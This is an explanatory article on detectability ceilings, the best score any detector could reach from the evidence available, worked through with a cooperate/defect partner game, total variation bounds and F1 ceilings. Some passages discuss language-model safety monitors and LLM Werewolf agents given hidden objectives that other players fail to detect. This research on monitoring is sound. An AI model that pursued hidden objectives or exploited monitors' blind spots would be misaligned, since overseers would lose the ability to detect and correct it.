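# Detectability ceilings: testing whether a behavioural difference can be seen at all in what an agent observes

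## What a detectability ceiling is and why a detection test needs one

A detectability ceiling is the best score any detector could reach using the information a test provides. Researchers need one when testing whether an agent can notice that another agent, or its environment, is behaving differently than before or than it expects. The agent being tested may be a language model playing a game with partners of unknown intent, a safety monitor reading another model's output, or a person at a screen. If the agent fails to notice the difference, either it missed the evidence or there was none. These failures call for different remedies, but researchers can't distinguish them from the agent's score alone.

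Suppose an observer plays ten rounds of a game in which each side can cooperate or defect (cheat). Its partner is one of two types: one defects in 10% of rounds, the other in 30%. The observer sees each defection only half the time, and an unseen defection looks exactly like cooperation. After ten rounds, it must say which type of partner it had. Over many games, half of them with each type, it answers correctly 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best possible score is about 70%. No method can classify every game correctly, because some games with the worse partner contain no visible defections and some with the better partner contain one or two. Without knowing the best possible score, we can't judge whether 60% is poor.

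The *observer* is the agent or monitor whose ability to notice a difference is being tested, and the *target* is the agent or environment whose behaviour may differ, here the partner. The *observation stream* is everything the observer receives during an episode. In this game, it consists of ten rounds that each show either a defection or apparent cooperation. The *hidden state* behind the stream includes the partner's type and the defections that nobody saw. The *ceiling* depends only on the stream and the scoring rule, so it is the same for every observer. The *floor* is the score an observer can reach without the relevant evidence, by guessing or by following a fixed rule such as always answering "10%".

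The distance between the observer's score and the ceiling is the *shortfall*. *The Oversight Gap*, a September 2026 preprint about monitors that look for one customer's private data leaking into another customer's session, calls this quantity the oversight gap. Its ceiling depends on the total variation distance between the two kinds of session, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

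### Hits, false alarms and the scores built on them

The vocabulary for scoring comes from signal detection theory, the mathematical study of how an observer decides from noisy evidence whether something is there. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, introduces it with a walker on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps. Someone is there or not, and the walker thinks so or not, which makes four possible outcomes. For the partner game, with 100 games of each type, an observer at 60% might produce these counts:

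| | Observer answers "30%" | Observer answers "10%" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner defects in 30% of rounds | 55 hits | 45 misses |
| Partner defects in 10% of rounds | 35 false alarms | 65 correct rejections |

The hit rate, or sensitivity, is 55%. The false-alarm rate is 35%, so the specificity, the share of normal cases the observer rightly passes, is 65%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 60%.

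Plain accuracy would give the same figure in this table, but only because the two types are equally common. If 950 games in 1,000 had the 10% partner, an observer that always answered "10%" would be right 95% of the time without detecting anything, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a preprint on language models that judge other models' output, recommends the measure because it does not depend on how common each class is. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, where J is Youden's J, an older statistic defined as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the table, J is 0.20, which gives a balanced accuracy of 60%.

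An observer can also trade one error for the other. If it answers "30%" at the slightest suspicion, it gets more hits and more false alarms from the same evidence. As Landy explains, the main benefit of signal detection theory is that it separates discriminability (how far apart the evidence places the two cases) from bias (how readily the observer says yes).

When the observer can give a degree of suspicion instead of a yes or no, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold moves. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explains, for radiology, that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. In a detection test, it is the probability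 that a randomly chosen changed case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, and a value of 0.5 is chance. AUROC does not depend on any particular threshold, so it need not reflect how a detector does at the threshold someone will actually use. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025), on the detection of machine-written text, warns of this and therefore also reports the hit rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. The same stream has different ceilings for balanced accuracy and AUROC, so a score and its ceiling have to be in the same measure.

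Butt (2026), in the single-author preprint *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, shows how much a ceiling can change the reading of a score. Researchers test fraud detection methods on data from Bitcoin-OTC, a trading network whose members rate one another. Methods that train without labelled examples have for years scored about 0.3 to 0.4 on F1, which combines the share of fraudsters caught with the share of accusations that are right. Those scores are low for a measure that runs from 0 to 1, but the median member has received only two ratings. For simulated "strategic" fraudsters placed in the real network, Butt puts the best possible F1 from two positive-or-negative ratings at 0.451.

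Assuming that one member in five is a fraudster closely reproduces Butt's published figures. At that share, a rule that accuses everybody scores 0.333, which sets the floor. The usable range between floor and ceiling is then about a tenth of the scale, and a score of 0.4 is in the middle of it.

Butt's own detector reached 95.1% of the ceiling for members with a median of two ratings, but only 76.2% for members with a median of nineteen. Its raw score improved with more ratings, but the ceiling rose faster, so the detector left more of the evidence unused for the members on whom it scored higher. The ceiling applies only to detectors that use each member's ratings in isolation and treat them as independent draws. A method that also uses who rated whom has a different observation stream and may score higher. Butt's conclusion that the constraint "is not algorithmic" therefore holds only for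 the restricted stream, not for the network as a whole.

### Whether the world differs, whether the observations differ, and whether the observer notices

A single detection score mixes these three questions together. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) defines each separately. In this framework, an agent never has direct access to the world. It receives only the output of a "perceptual operator", which is the sensors and any processing that comes before the agent.

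*World novelty* compares the present state of the world with every state that the agent has been through. The state is novel if even the closest of them differs by more than a set threshold:

$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_w(w, w') > \delta_w$$

Here $w'$ is the present state, $E_t$ the record of past states, $D_w$ a measure of difference suited to the task, and $\delta_w$ the threshold. *Observation novelty* is defined by the same comparison, made after the states have passed through the perceptual operator. *Agent novelty* occurs when the agent cannot match the observation to any state it knows, or assigns it to a state reserved for novelty.

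Boult and colleagues say that in general only an oracle can determine that a world state is truly novel, because the definition depends on the complete record of world states and the true measure of difference. An agent has neither, so the designer of a detection test has to supply them.

Something can be novel under one definition but not another. Boult and colleagues call a change in the world "imperceptible" novelty if it leaves the observations as they were. They call a change that the agent does not register "ignored" novelty, whether the agent overlooked good evidence or had none. A detectability ceiling has to separate those two cases, and Boult and colleagues do so only when they cross the categories, which makes "imperceptible ignored" a separate category. A transmission glitch can also make an unchanged scene look new, which they call "faux" novelty.

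The worked example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not the strength of its own push. If that strength changes, the cart moves differently from what the agent's model predicts, so the change still affects the observations. If the setup also included a second cart that the agent could not see and that never affected the first, any change to that second cart would be imperceptible, however large.

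Boult and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that an agent acting on the wrong value for gravity or the push often balanced the pole just as well as before. Steady performance is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent has detected a change. An agent may miss a visible change and still do well because the change does not matter for the task.

In the partner game, both types of partner can produce the same sequences of ten rounds, but with different probabilities. The ceiling measures how distinguishable the two types are from these observations. When two behaviours produce identical streams of observations, the ceiling equals the floor. *The Agent Knew* (2026) proves that until the decisive fact enters an AI agent's context, every monitor that reads the context has an AUROC of 0.5, even if it can also read the model's internal activations. A more capable detector or more data of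 the same kind cannot resolve such a case. *SIFT* (2026) argues the same for tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful.

The observations can also differ by more than the target's behaviour would suggest, so a ceiling computed from that behaviour instead of from what the observer receives can be wrong. One type of simulated attacker in Butt's study was meant to behave well 85% of the time, close to the 90% of honest members. Honest members marked these attackers down anyway, and only 50.3% of the ratings the attackers received were positive. The F1 ceiling would have been 0.333 based on the attack's specification, but it was 0.414 based on the measured ratings.

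Recent work with language models shows that this question is hard to settle by inspection. *Even More Deception* (2026), a July preprint, had language models play Werewolf, a game of hidden roles with public discussion, votes and secret night actions, and gave some players objectives that the others did not expect. It converted the players' texts into embeddings, numerical vectors that lie close together for similar texts. The private reasoning formed separate clusters for different objectives, but the public messages overlapped heavily and the votes barely changed. The uncompromised players remained "fundamentally blind", in the preprint's words, even when they were periodically asked whether another player might be deviating.

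A failed detection test could mean that the observer missed the evidence or that there was too little evidence to find. The overlap makes the second explanation plausible, but it shows only that one numerical summary of the messages fails to separate the objectives. That summary could leave out a telling sentence or a pattern across several rounds. Deciding between the explanations requires an estimate of the best score that anyone could reach from the public messages and votes.

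*BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting people's decisions from records of their past behaviour, uses the same distinction to identify what needs fixing. It reruns its prediction tasks with stronger signals than a model would normally get. A large improvement suggests "interface failure", where the records contain usable structure but the model receives them in the wrong form. If the stronger signals do not help, the problem is more likely to be "observability failure", where the answer depends on something the data never captured and better retrieval or memory would not help. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) examines the evaluation itself, using an oracle that knows the hidden state to check whether the test could show an improvement at all.

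### Ideal observers and noise ceilings

The idea is much older than tests of AI agents. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, imagined an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They derived the best receiver for several cases. Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, described the resulting "ideal observer", which calculates without error how many times more probable the input is with a signal than without one. It reports a signal when this likelihood ratio is high enough. Tanner added that each situation has its own ideal observer, because the computation depends on the possible signals, the noise and the goal.

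In vision the limit is partly physical. Light arrives as photons at random moments, so even an ideal observer would sometimes confuse a faint spot with its background. De Vries and Rose worked out this limit in the 1940s. According to Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, later researchers used it less than one might expect, partly because people often did not perform as the ideal observer predicted. Geisler thought this was a bad reason to neglect it, because the ideal observer is meant to model the limits on human performance rather than the performance itself, and a poor fit shows that later stages of vision lose information.

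*Ideal Observers and Efficiency* (Gold, Abbey, Tjan and colleagues, 2009) describes the measure that grew out of this work, efficiency, which is the square of the observer's sensitivity divided by the square of the ideal observer's. If someone does worse on one task than on another, the stimuli may carry less information or the person may use less of it. We can't tell which from raw scores, but we can from efficiency, because the ideal observer is given the same stimuli.

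The comparison is fair only if both sides have the same information, a condition that is easy to break. *Optimality of Human Contour Integration* compared people with an ideal model at finding contours hidden among scattered edges. The model was given the exact parameters used to generate each contour, while the participants did not know which kind of contour to expect. This difference in information explained much more of the participants' shortfall than noise in their decisions, which explained only a small part.

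Neuroscientists use a related idea, the *noise ceiling*, when they compare models of the brain with measurements. The measurements are noisy and people differ, so even a perfectly correct model would not get a perfect score. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* gives an upper and a lower bound on the score such a model could reach. The upper bound is the score of the pattern that best fits all participants at once, which no model can beat. The lower bound comes from fitting the pattern to all participants but one and testing it on the one left out. A detectability ceiling instead limits how well an observer can tell two behaviours apart. Either ceiling may itself be an estimate, and an estimate from above errs on the high side, while one from below errs on the low side.

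## The mathematical limit on detection

The ceiling on detection depends on how much two probability distributions differ. $P_0$ is the distribution of observation streams when the target behaves normally, and $P_1$ is the distribution when its behaviour has changed. If every stream is equally probable under both, no detector can do better than chance. If no stream can occur under both, a detector that knows the two distributions never makes a mistake. Total variation distance (TV) measures where the two distributions lie between these extremes, and it determines the exact ceiling on balanced accuracy.

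### The bound on balanced accuracy

An event is any set of streams, for example all games with at most one visible defection. In symbols, the largest difference in the probability of any one event is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\max_A\,[P_1(A)-P_0(A)]=\tfrac12\sum_x|P_1(x)-P_0(x)|$$

The second form adds up the differences stream by stream. It halves the total because $P_1$'s total excess probability on some streams equals its total shortfall on others, so the sum counts the same amount twice.

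Every detector that answers "changed" or "normal" defines an event, namely the set $A$ of streams to which it answers "changed". Its hit rate is $P_1(A)$ and its false-alarm rate is $P_0(A)$. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

$$\tfrac12\,[P_1(A)+1-P_0(A)]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,[P_1(A)-P_0(A)]\le\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

A detector that decides some cases at random is a mixture of deterministic detectors, so its score is an average of theirs and cannot exceed the best of them. This completes the proof. *The Oversight Gap* treats the inequality as a classical result and compares nine language-model monitors with the limit it sets. Most of them scored far below that limit.

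A detector reaches the bound by answering "changed" exactly when the stream $x$ it observes is more probable under $P_1$ than under $P_0$, which means that the likelihood ratio $P_1(x)/P_0(x)$ is above 1. Answering "changed" for any other stream would add at least as much to the false-alarm rate as to the hit rate, and failing to do so for one of these streams would lower the hit rate by more than the false-alarm rate. This rule is the *likelihood-ratio test*, and it uses the same calculation as Tanner's ideal observer.

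The cut-off of 1 is right for balanced accuracy, which weights the two kinds of error equally. If false alarms are worse than misses, the cut-off should be higher, but the detector should still rank streams by their likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no other detector with the same false-alarm rate has a higher hit rate.

### Ten rounds with the partner

In the partner game, one type defects in 10% of rounds and the other in 30%. Suppose at first that the observer sees every defection. Ten rounds can produce 1,024 different sequences, but if the rounds are independent, only the number of defections carries information about the type. Each defection multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 (30% divided by 10%), and each cooperation multiplies it by 0.78 (70% divided by 90%).

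| Defections seen | Probability, 10% partner | Probability, 30% partner | Likelihood ratio | Balanced accuracy if the observer answers "30%" from this count up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 12.1% | 0.31 | 66.0% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 23.3% | 1.21 | **79.3%** |
| 3 | 5.7% | 26.7% | 4.65 | 77.4% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 20.0% | 17.9 | 66.9% |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | 15.0% | 92 | 57.4% |

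The ratio first exceeds 1 at two defections, so the best rule is to answer "30%" after two or more. This rule correctly identifies 85.1% of the worse partners and misclassifies 26.4% of the better ones. The difference between these two rates is the TV, 0.587, so the ceiling on accuracy is 79.3%.

Now hide half of the defections at random. The visible rates fall to 5% and 15%.

| Defections seen | Probability, 10% partner | Probability, 30% partner | Likelihood ratio | Balanced accuracy if the observer answers "30%" from this count up |
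|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 19.7% | 0.33 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 34.7% | 1.10 | **70.1%** |
| 2 | 7.5% | 27.6% | 3.70 | 68.5% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 13.0% | 12.4 | 58.4% |
| 4 or more | 0.1% | 5.0% | 49 | 52.4% |

The best threshold drops from two defections to one. The total variation distance is 0.402, so the ceiling on accuracy is 70.1%. An observer that kept the threshold at two would be 1.5 percentage points less accurate.

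A visible defection is as strong evidence as before, because 15% is still three times 5%. Apparent cooperation is weaker evidence because it may now conceal a defection, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.89 instead of 0.78. Visible defections are also rarer. When everything is visible, fewer than 3% of the worse partner's games show no defection. Now nearly a fifth do, and the best detector gets all of those wrong.

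### The bound on AUROC

The same inequality limits the whole curve of hit rates against false-alarm rates. Since $P_1(A)-P_0(A)$ never exceeds TV, the hit rate can never exceed the false-alarm rate plus TV, and it cannot exceed 1. Writing $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the area under this capped line is

$$\int_0^1\min(f+\mathrm{TV},\,1)\,df=\frac{(1-\mathrm{TV})^2}{2}+\mathrm{TV}(1-\mathrm{TV})+\mathrm{TV}=\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

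The first two terms are the area under the sloping part, which runs until $f=1-\mathrm{TV}$, and the third is the area under the flat part. The formula gives 0.915 for the partner game when every defection is visible and 0.821 when half are hidden.

The likelihood-ratio test does not in general attain the value this formula gives, although Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) claim that it does in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, where they apply the formula to detectors that separate machine-written from human text. The test meets the sloping line at the false-alarm rate where the cut-off is 1, but it can lie below the line everywhere else. In the fully visible game with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the line gives a hit rate of 63.7%, but no detector can exceed 52.3%. Integrating the test's actual curve gives a best AUROC of 0.870 for the visible game and 0.763 for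 the half-hidden one. A researcher who treated the formula as the ceiling would wrongly conclude that a perfect observer's AUROC was about 0.05 too low.

The formula is exact only when each stream is impossible under $P_0$, impossible under $P_1$, or equally probable under both. The best AUROC can be as low as $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$, which is also the ceiling on balanced accuracy. This happens in the main family of test cases in *The Oversight Gap*, where a leaked value is of an obviously wrong type with probability λ (a blood group where an address should be) and otherwise looks exactly like a legitimate one, so TV equals λ. The best detector ranks the obvious leaks above everything else and does no better than chance on the rest, so its AUROC is $\lambda+\tfrac12(1-\lambda)$. TV therefore determines the ceiling on balanced accuracy but gives only a range for the ceiling on AUROC,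 which has to be calculated from the full curve.

### Why processing cannot raise a ceiling

A detector that reads only a summary of an observation stream, its embeddings, or a second model's analysis of it cannot beat the bound. The processing step and the detector together are one detector that reads the original stream, and the bound already covers every such detector. This is the data-processing inequality. It also holds when the processing is random, so randomly hiding half of the partner's defections could only lower the ceiling or leave it unchanged.

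How much a step lowers the ceiling depends on the score. If the observer in the half-hidden game learns only whether it saw any defection, the ceiling on balanced accuracy stays at 70.1%, because the best rule uses only that information. The ceiling on AUROC falls from 0.763 to 0.701, because the observer can no longer rank a game with three defections above a game with one. In the fully visible game, giving the observer only this information lowers the ceiling on balanced accuracy from 79.3% to 66.0%.

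Processing can still help a particular detector, even when it lowers the ceiling on detection. Butt reduced ratings on a scale from −10 to +10 to either positive or not positive, which discarded about 14% of the information that each rating carried about "strategic" fraudsters. Yet a simple detector based on a moving average improved slightly, from an AUROC of 0.704 to 0.719, averaged over eight kinds of attack. The original ratings were awkward for this detector because 56% of them were +1.

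An observer that asks the partner a question, or runs a system a second time, collects a longer stream rather than processing the one it has. The longer stream has its own detectability ceiling.

### How evidence accumulates

More observations never lower the ceiling, because a detector can always ignore the extra ones. A single fully visible round of the partner game has a TV of 0.2 and a ceiling of 60%. Ten rounds raise the TV to 0.587, about three times the single-round value, and longer games raise it further.

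For small differences, the number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Suppose a partner defects in half of all rounds before a change and in a share $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ of them afterwards. Over $n$ rounds, the change adds about $n\varepsilon$ defections, while chance alone moves the count by about $\sqrt n/2$ in either direction. The change stands out only when $n\varepsilon$ is a few times larger than $\sqrt n$, so $n$ must be some multiple of $1/\varepsilon^2$. To detect a difference half as large, an observer needs four times as many rounds.

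*The Oversight Gap* proves a version of this limit for replays, in which a tester runs a system repeatedly with and without another customer's data present to see whether its answers depend on that data. Distinguishing a difference of size ε from no difference takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ replays under each condition, even if every answer is just yes or no. One replay under each condition is enough if the system always gives the same answer under the same condition and the two answers differ, but ordinary randomness in the system's wording makes a statistical comparison necessary.

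Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that detecting machine-written text becomes impossible as the TV between human and machine writing shrinks. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that this limit applies to a single text. Someone who wants to know whether a social-media account is a bot can collect many posts, and the TV between collections of human and machine posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, if the two distributions differ at all. This argument is sound for independent posts, but ten posts that repeat one another provide little more evidence than one, and a monitor may have to decide long before the collection is large enough.

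The $1/\varepsilon^2$ rule also depends on which rates are being compared. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study how many independent observations a detector needs to tell two known distributions $p$ and $q$ apart. When both are equally likely beforehand, the number grows as the inverse of the Hellinger divergence, $1-\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}$. For defection rates of 50% and $50\%+\varepsilon$, the divergence is about $\varepsilon^2/2$, which reproduces the rule. For rates of 0 and $\varepsilon$, it is about $\varepsilon/2$, so the number of rounds grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, because a single defection rules out a partner that never defects. Reaching a balanced accuracy of 95% takes about 27,000 rounds if the rates are 50% and 51%, but only about 230 if they are 0% and 1%.

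The number of rounds needed can also depend on which type is rare. Suppose the observer is looking for a type that makes up only a small share α of partners, and wants its overall error to be well below α. Finding rare defectors among partners that never defect takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, however rare the defectors are. Finding rare partners that never defect among occasional defectors takes longer by a factor that grows as $\log(1/\alpha)$, because only a long run of rounds without a defection can outweigh the low initial odds that a partner is of the rare type.

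All of this assumes that the detector knows both distributions. An observer that has only a sample of normal behaviour and a sample of current behaviour, and must decide whether they come from the same source, faces a harder problem known as two-sample closeness testing. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that the number of observations it needs is of the order of

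$$\max\left\{\frac{m^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{m^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right\}$$

where $m$ is the number of possible outcomes and ε is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the TV. Their test counts how often each outcome occurs in the first sample, $a_i$, and in the second, $b_i$. Over all outcomes that occur at least once, it then adds up

$$Z=\sum_i\left[\frac{(a_i-b_i)^2}{a_i+b_i}-1\right]$$

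If the sources are the same, each squared difference on average equals the total count for that outcome, so $Z$ averages zero. A clearly positive value means the sources differ. The test doesn't require estimating either distribution in full, which would take on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ observations.

An observer who does not know what to look for needs more observations as $m$ grows. A thousand times as many possible outcomes multiply the first term by 100 and the second by about 32. Increasing confidence has a smaller effect. According to the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), reducing the chance of error from one in ten to one in a thousand at most triples the number of observations. An observer can reduce $m$ by attending to a single feature, such as whether the partner defected, but if the change is in some other feature, no number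 of observations will reveal it.

### Ceilings on F1 in sparse rating networks

The rating-network study of June 2026 uses F1, which TV does not determine. F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of the number of cases flagged and the number of truly positive cases. Unlike balanced accuracy, it depends on how common positive cases are. If positive cases make up a share π of all cases, a rule that flags everything scores $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is 0.02 when π is 1%, 0.333 when it is 20% and 0.667 when it is 50%.

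Butt derives the ceiling from Bayes' rule in a preprint. The detector combines the share of fraudsters with a member's positive and negative ratings to calculate the posterior probability that the member is a fraudster. Butt then states as a theorem that accusing everyone whose posterior is above 0.5 gives the best possible F1. That threshold minimises the number of wrong answers, but it is generally too high to maximise F1.

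Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the best threshold is half of the best attainable F1. Flagging one more case that is positive with probability $s$ adds $2s$ on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if $2s$ is larger than its present value. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold cannot exceed 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only for a perfect detector.

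The difference is large for members with two ratings. The table uses the positive-rating rates that Butt measured, with one member in five a fraudster. Honest members received 90% positive ratings and "strategic" fraudsters 69.9%. In the "bad-mouth" attack, where fraudsters also give honest members poor ratings, the rates were 73.1% for honest members and 50.3% for fraudsters.

| Rule | F1, strategic attack | F1, bad-mouth attack |
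|---|---|---|
| Accuse if the posterior is above 0.5 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Accuse if at least one of the two ratings is not positive | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| Accuse everybody | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Under the 0.5 rule, the detector accuses a strategic fraudster only after two bad ratings, and only 9% of these fraudsters receive two. In the bad-mouth attack, even two bad ratings leave the posterior at 0.46, so the detector never accuses anyone. In both columns, the rule does worse than accusing everyone.

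Butt's published ceilings, 0.451 and 0.414, match the second row, apart from rounding in the measured rates, but do not match the rule in the theorem. They therefore appear to be correct ceilings for two ratings, with the error in the stated rule. Anyone who implemented that rule as an oracle would get a ceiling that ordinary detectors could easily beat.

In one published comparison, a detector scores above its ceiling. For members with a single rating, Butt reports an F1 of 0.494 against a ceiling of 0.487, or 101.6% of the ceiling. A small excess can arise by chance in a finite sample, or if fraudsters make up more than a fifth of the members with one rating, since F1 rises with their share. Either way, the efficiencies in that study are accurate to a few percentage points at best.

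The F1 ceiling can also be at the floor when the evidence does differ between the two behaviours. At the rates in the bad-mouth attack's specification, 85% against 90%, two ratings have a TV of 0.0875, so the ceiling on balanced accuracy is 54.4%, slightly above chance. The F1 ceiling stays at the floor because the evidence is too weak for any selective rule to score higher than accusing everybody.

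Whether a detector should flag a case can depend on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case that is positive with probability 0.1. The rule that maximises F1 flags this case if it is the most suspicious in its batch. But if all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the rule does not flag it. A ceiling on F1 therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the observation stream.

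### The bound holds for one pair of behaviours

The ceiling depends on the two distributions that TV compares, so it changes with the change in behaviour being tested. If the worse partner defected in 20% of rounds instead of 30%, the ceiling for ten fully visible rounds would be 68.0% instead of 79.3%. Partners with the same average defection rate can also have different ceilings. A partner that always cooperates for seven rounds and then defects for three also has a rate of 30%, but the 10% partner produces that exact sequence in only about one game in 2,000. The ceiling for this partner is above 99.9%, though only for a detector given the sequence in advance.

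Uncertainty about the kind of change lowers the ceiling. Suppose that a changed partner either never defects or defects in 30% of rounds, with equal probability. The ceiling for telling either one alone from the 10% partner is about 80% (82.6% for the partner that never defects). For the mixture, the ceiling is 70.2%, and the best rule is to answer "changed" after no defections or after three or more, and "normal" after one or two. A researcher who tests for several changes at once should compute the ceiling for the mixture that the observer faces, because using the separate ceilings would exaggerate the observer's shortfall.

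The bound is also easily confused with an older result about what a single transcript can prove. For any transcript, one can imagine both a compliant system and a leaking system that would produce it, so no transcript proves a leak by logic alone. *The Oversight Gap* points out that this does not imply that TV is zero for a particular pair of systems. One of them may produce the transcript a thousand times as often as the other.

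### The bound ignores the cost of computing

The likelihood-ratio test is easy to compute for ten rounds of the partner game, where a detector only has to compare eleven possible counts. For richer streams, the best detector may need a computation that nobody could finish, and the bound does not account for this.

Mathematicians have studied the problem most closely in the search for communities in networks. The standard model, the stochastic block model, assigns each node to one of $q$ communities and then links pairs of nodes with a probability that depends on their communities. A detector must work out the communities from the links. In *Finite-size analysis of the detectability limit of the stochastic block model*, Young, Desrosiers and colleagues (2017) use a definition of detectability much like that of a ceiling. They ask whether an observer with unlimited computing time, who knows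 the complete generating process and its parameters, would find the observed network more probable under the community structure than under links placed uniformly at random.

Efficient algorithms have their own limit, which depends on the average number of links per node, $d$, and on λ, a measure of how strongly links favour a node's own community. When $d\lambda^2$ is above 1, known algorithms recover the communities better than chance, in a running time that grows only as a power of the network's size. When it is below 1 and there are two communities, no method can do this in a very large network, because the links do not contain enough information. With five or more communities, the links do contain enough information in part of the range below 1, as the preprint *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2026) explains. In that part of the range, searching every possible assignment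 of nodes to communities would recover the communities better than chance, but no known efficient algorithm does. For 100 nodes and five communities, there are about $8\times10^{69}$ assignments to search.

In that range, an observer could score at chance, far below the ceiling, and still have missed nothing that a feasible computation could find. Nobody has proved that every efficient algorithm fails there. The evidence is mainly proofs of failure for one broad class, algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the network's links. Another preprint, *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026), extends the evidence to algorithms that are much slower but still far faster than exhaustive search, provided the number of communities is small compared with the eighth root of the number of nodes.

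Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*, show that the barrier does not always hold. When the number of communities is far larger than the square root of the number of nodes, an efficient algorithm recovers them below the supposed limit. They also show that with a growing number of communities, it is easy to detect that communities exist, even where it is hard to find out who belongs to which. An observer may therefore be able to notice a difference even when the barrier would prevent it from describing that difference.

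The failure of one efficient method is even weaker evidence that a difference is undetectable. *Higher order trade-offs in hypergraph community detection* (Li, Schaub and Peel, 2026) compares two ways of finding communities in networks where a single link can join more than two nodes. One is a fast spectral method, which reads the communities from the eigenvectors of a matrix. The other is belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each node's probable membership from those of its neighbours. Both methods stop working at the same signal strength if all links join the same number of nodes. When link sizes are mixed, the spectral method fails at some signal strengths where belief propagation still works, although belief propagation needs to know the parameters of the model that generated the network.

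## What the oracle may know and how it is built

To find a ceiling, a researcher needs a reference detector, or oracle, and has to decide what information to give it. An oracle can read the hidden state, work from the observer's stream with full knowledge of how each behaviour generates observations, or learn from labelled examples. These oracles can score very differently on the same test, and each score supports a different conclusion about what the observer could have noticed.

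### Three oracles in the partner game

A *state oracle* reads something the observer never sees. In the partner game with half of the defections hidden, it could read the partner's type from the program that runs the game and be right every time. Its score would be just as high if the observer saw nothing, so the score proves only that the researcher set up two conditions.

A state oracle that reads all of the partner's moves, but not its type, is more informative. It scores 79.3%, the ceiling for the fully visible game. Any score reliably above 50% shows that the two types behave differently. This is worth checking when the target is a language model that has been told to change its behaviour, because the model may ignore the instruction. There would then be no difference to detect, and an oracle that reads the moves would score 50%, but one that reads the instruction would still score 100%.

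An *observation-limited oracle* receives the same ten rounds as the observer. Its only advantages are that it has the visible defection rates, 5% and 15%, and applies the likelihood-ratio test without error. Its score of 70.1% is the exact ceiling for the observer.

A *trained oracle* is a classifier fitted to games whose partner type the researcher knows. It isn't given those rates, so it has to learn from the games what separates the types. Its average score on new games cannot exceed the ceiling of 70.1%, so it estimates that ceiling from below.

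| Oracle | What it reads | Score with half the defections hidden | What the score proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| State oracle (type) | The partner's type | 100% | The test has two conditions |
| State oracle (moves) | Every move, including hidden defections | 79.3% | The two types behave differently |
| Observation-limited oracle | The observer's stream, with the true rates | 70.1% | The best score any observer could reach |
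| Trained oracle | The observer's stream, after training on labelled games | At most 70.1% on average | The ceiling is at least this high |

These scores also divide up the errors of an observer that answers correctly 60% of the time, 40 points below the oracle that reads the type. Of those points, 20.7 are unavoidable even with every move in view, because ten moves aren't enough to identify the type with certainty. Another 9.2 are due to the hidden defections, and the remaining 10.1 are the observer's own shortfall.

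An observation-limited oracle is easy to build when the researcher wrote the target as a program with known probabilities. If there are too many possible streams to list, the researcher can sample streams from each behaviour, apply the likelihood-ratio test to each stream, and count how often the test is right. This estimates the ceiling, with a sampling error that shrinks as more streams are drawn. If the hidden state changes during an episode, the oracle has to update the probability of every possible state after each observation, which is called Bayes filtering.

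When the target is a language model, the probability of a message is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the message's successive tokens (words or parts of words). A researcher with access to those probabilities can compare how likely the same message is under two sets of instructions. This comparison is impractical when the model reasons privately before writing the message, because the message's probability is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it. A trained oracle is then usually the only option.

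### Information and permitted actions

*Verify Claims, Not Scores*, a single-author preprint, provides a formula that covers all of these references:

$$J^{*}(I,A)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi(I,A)}J(\pi)$$

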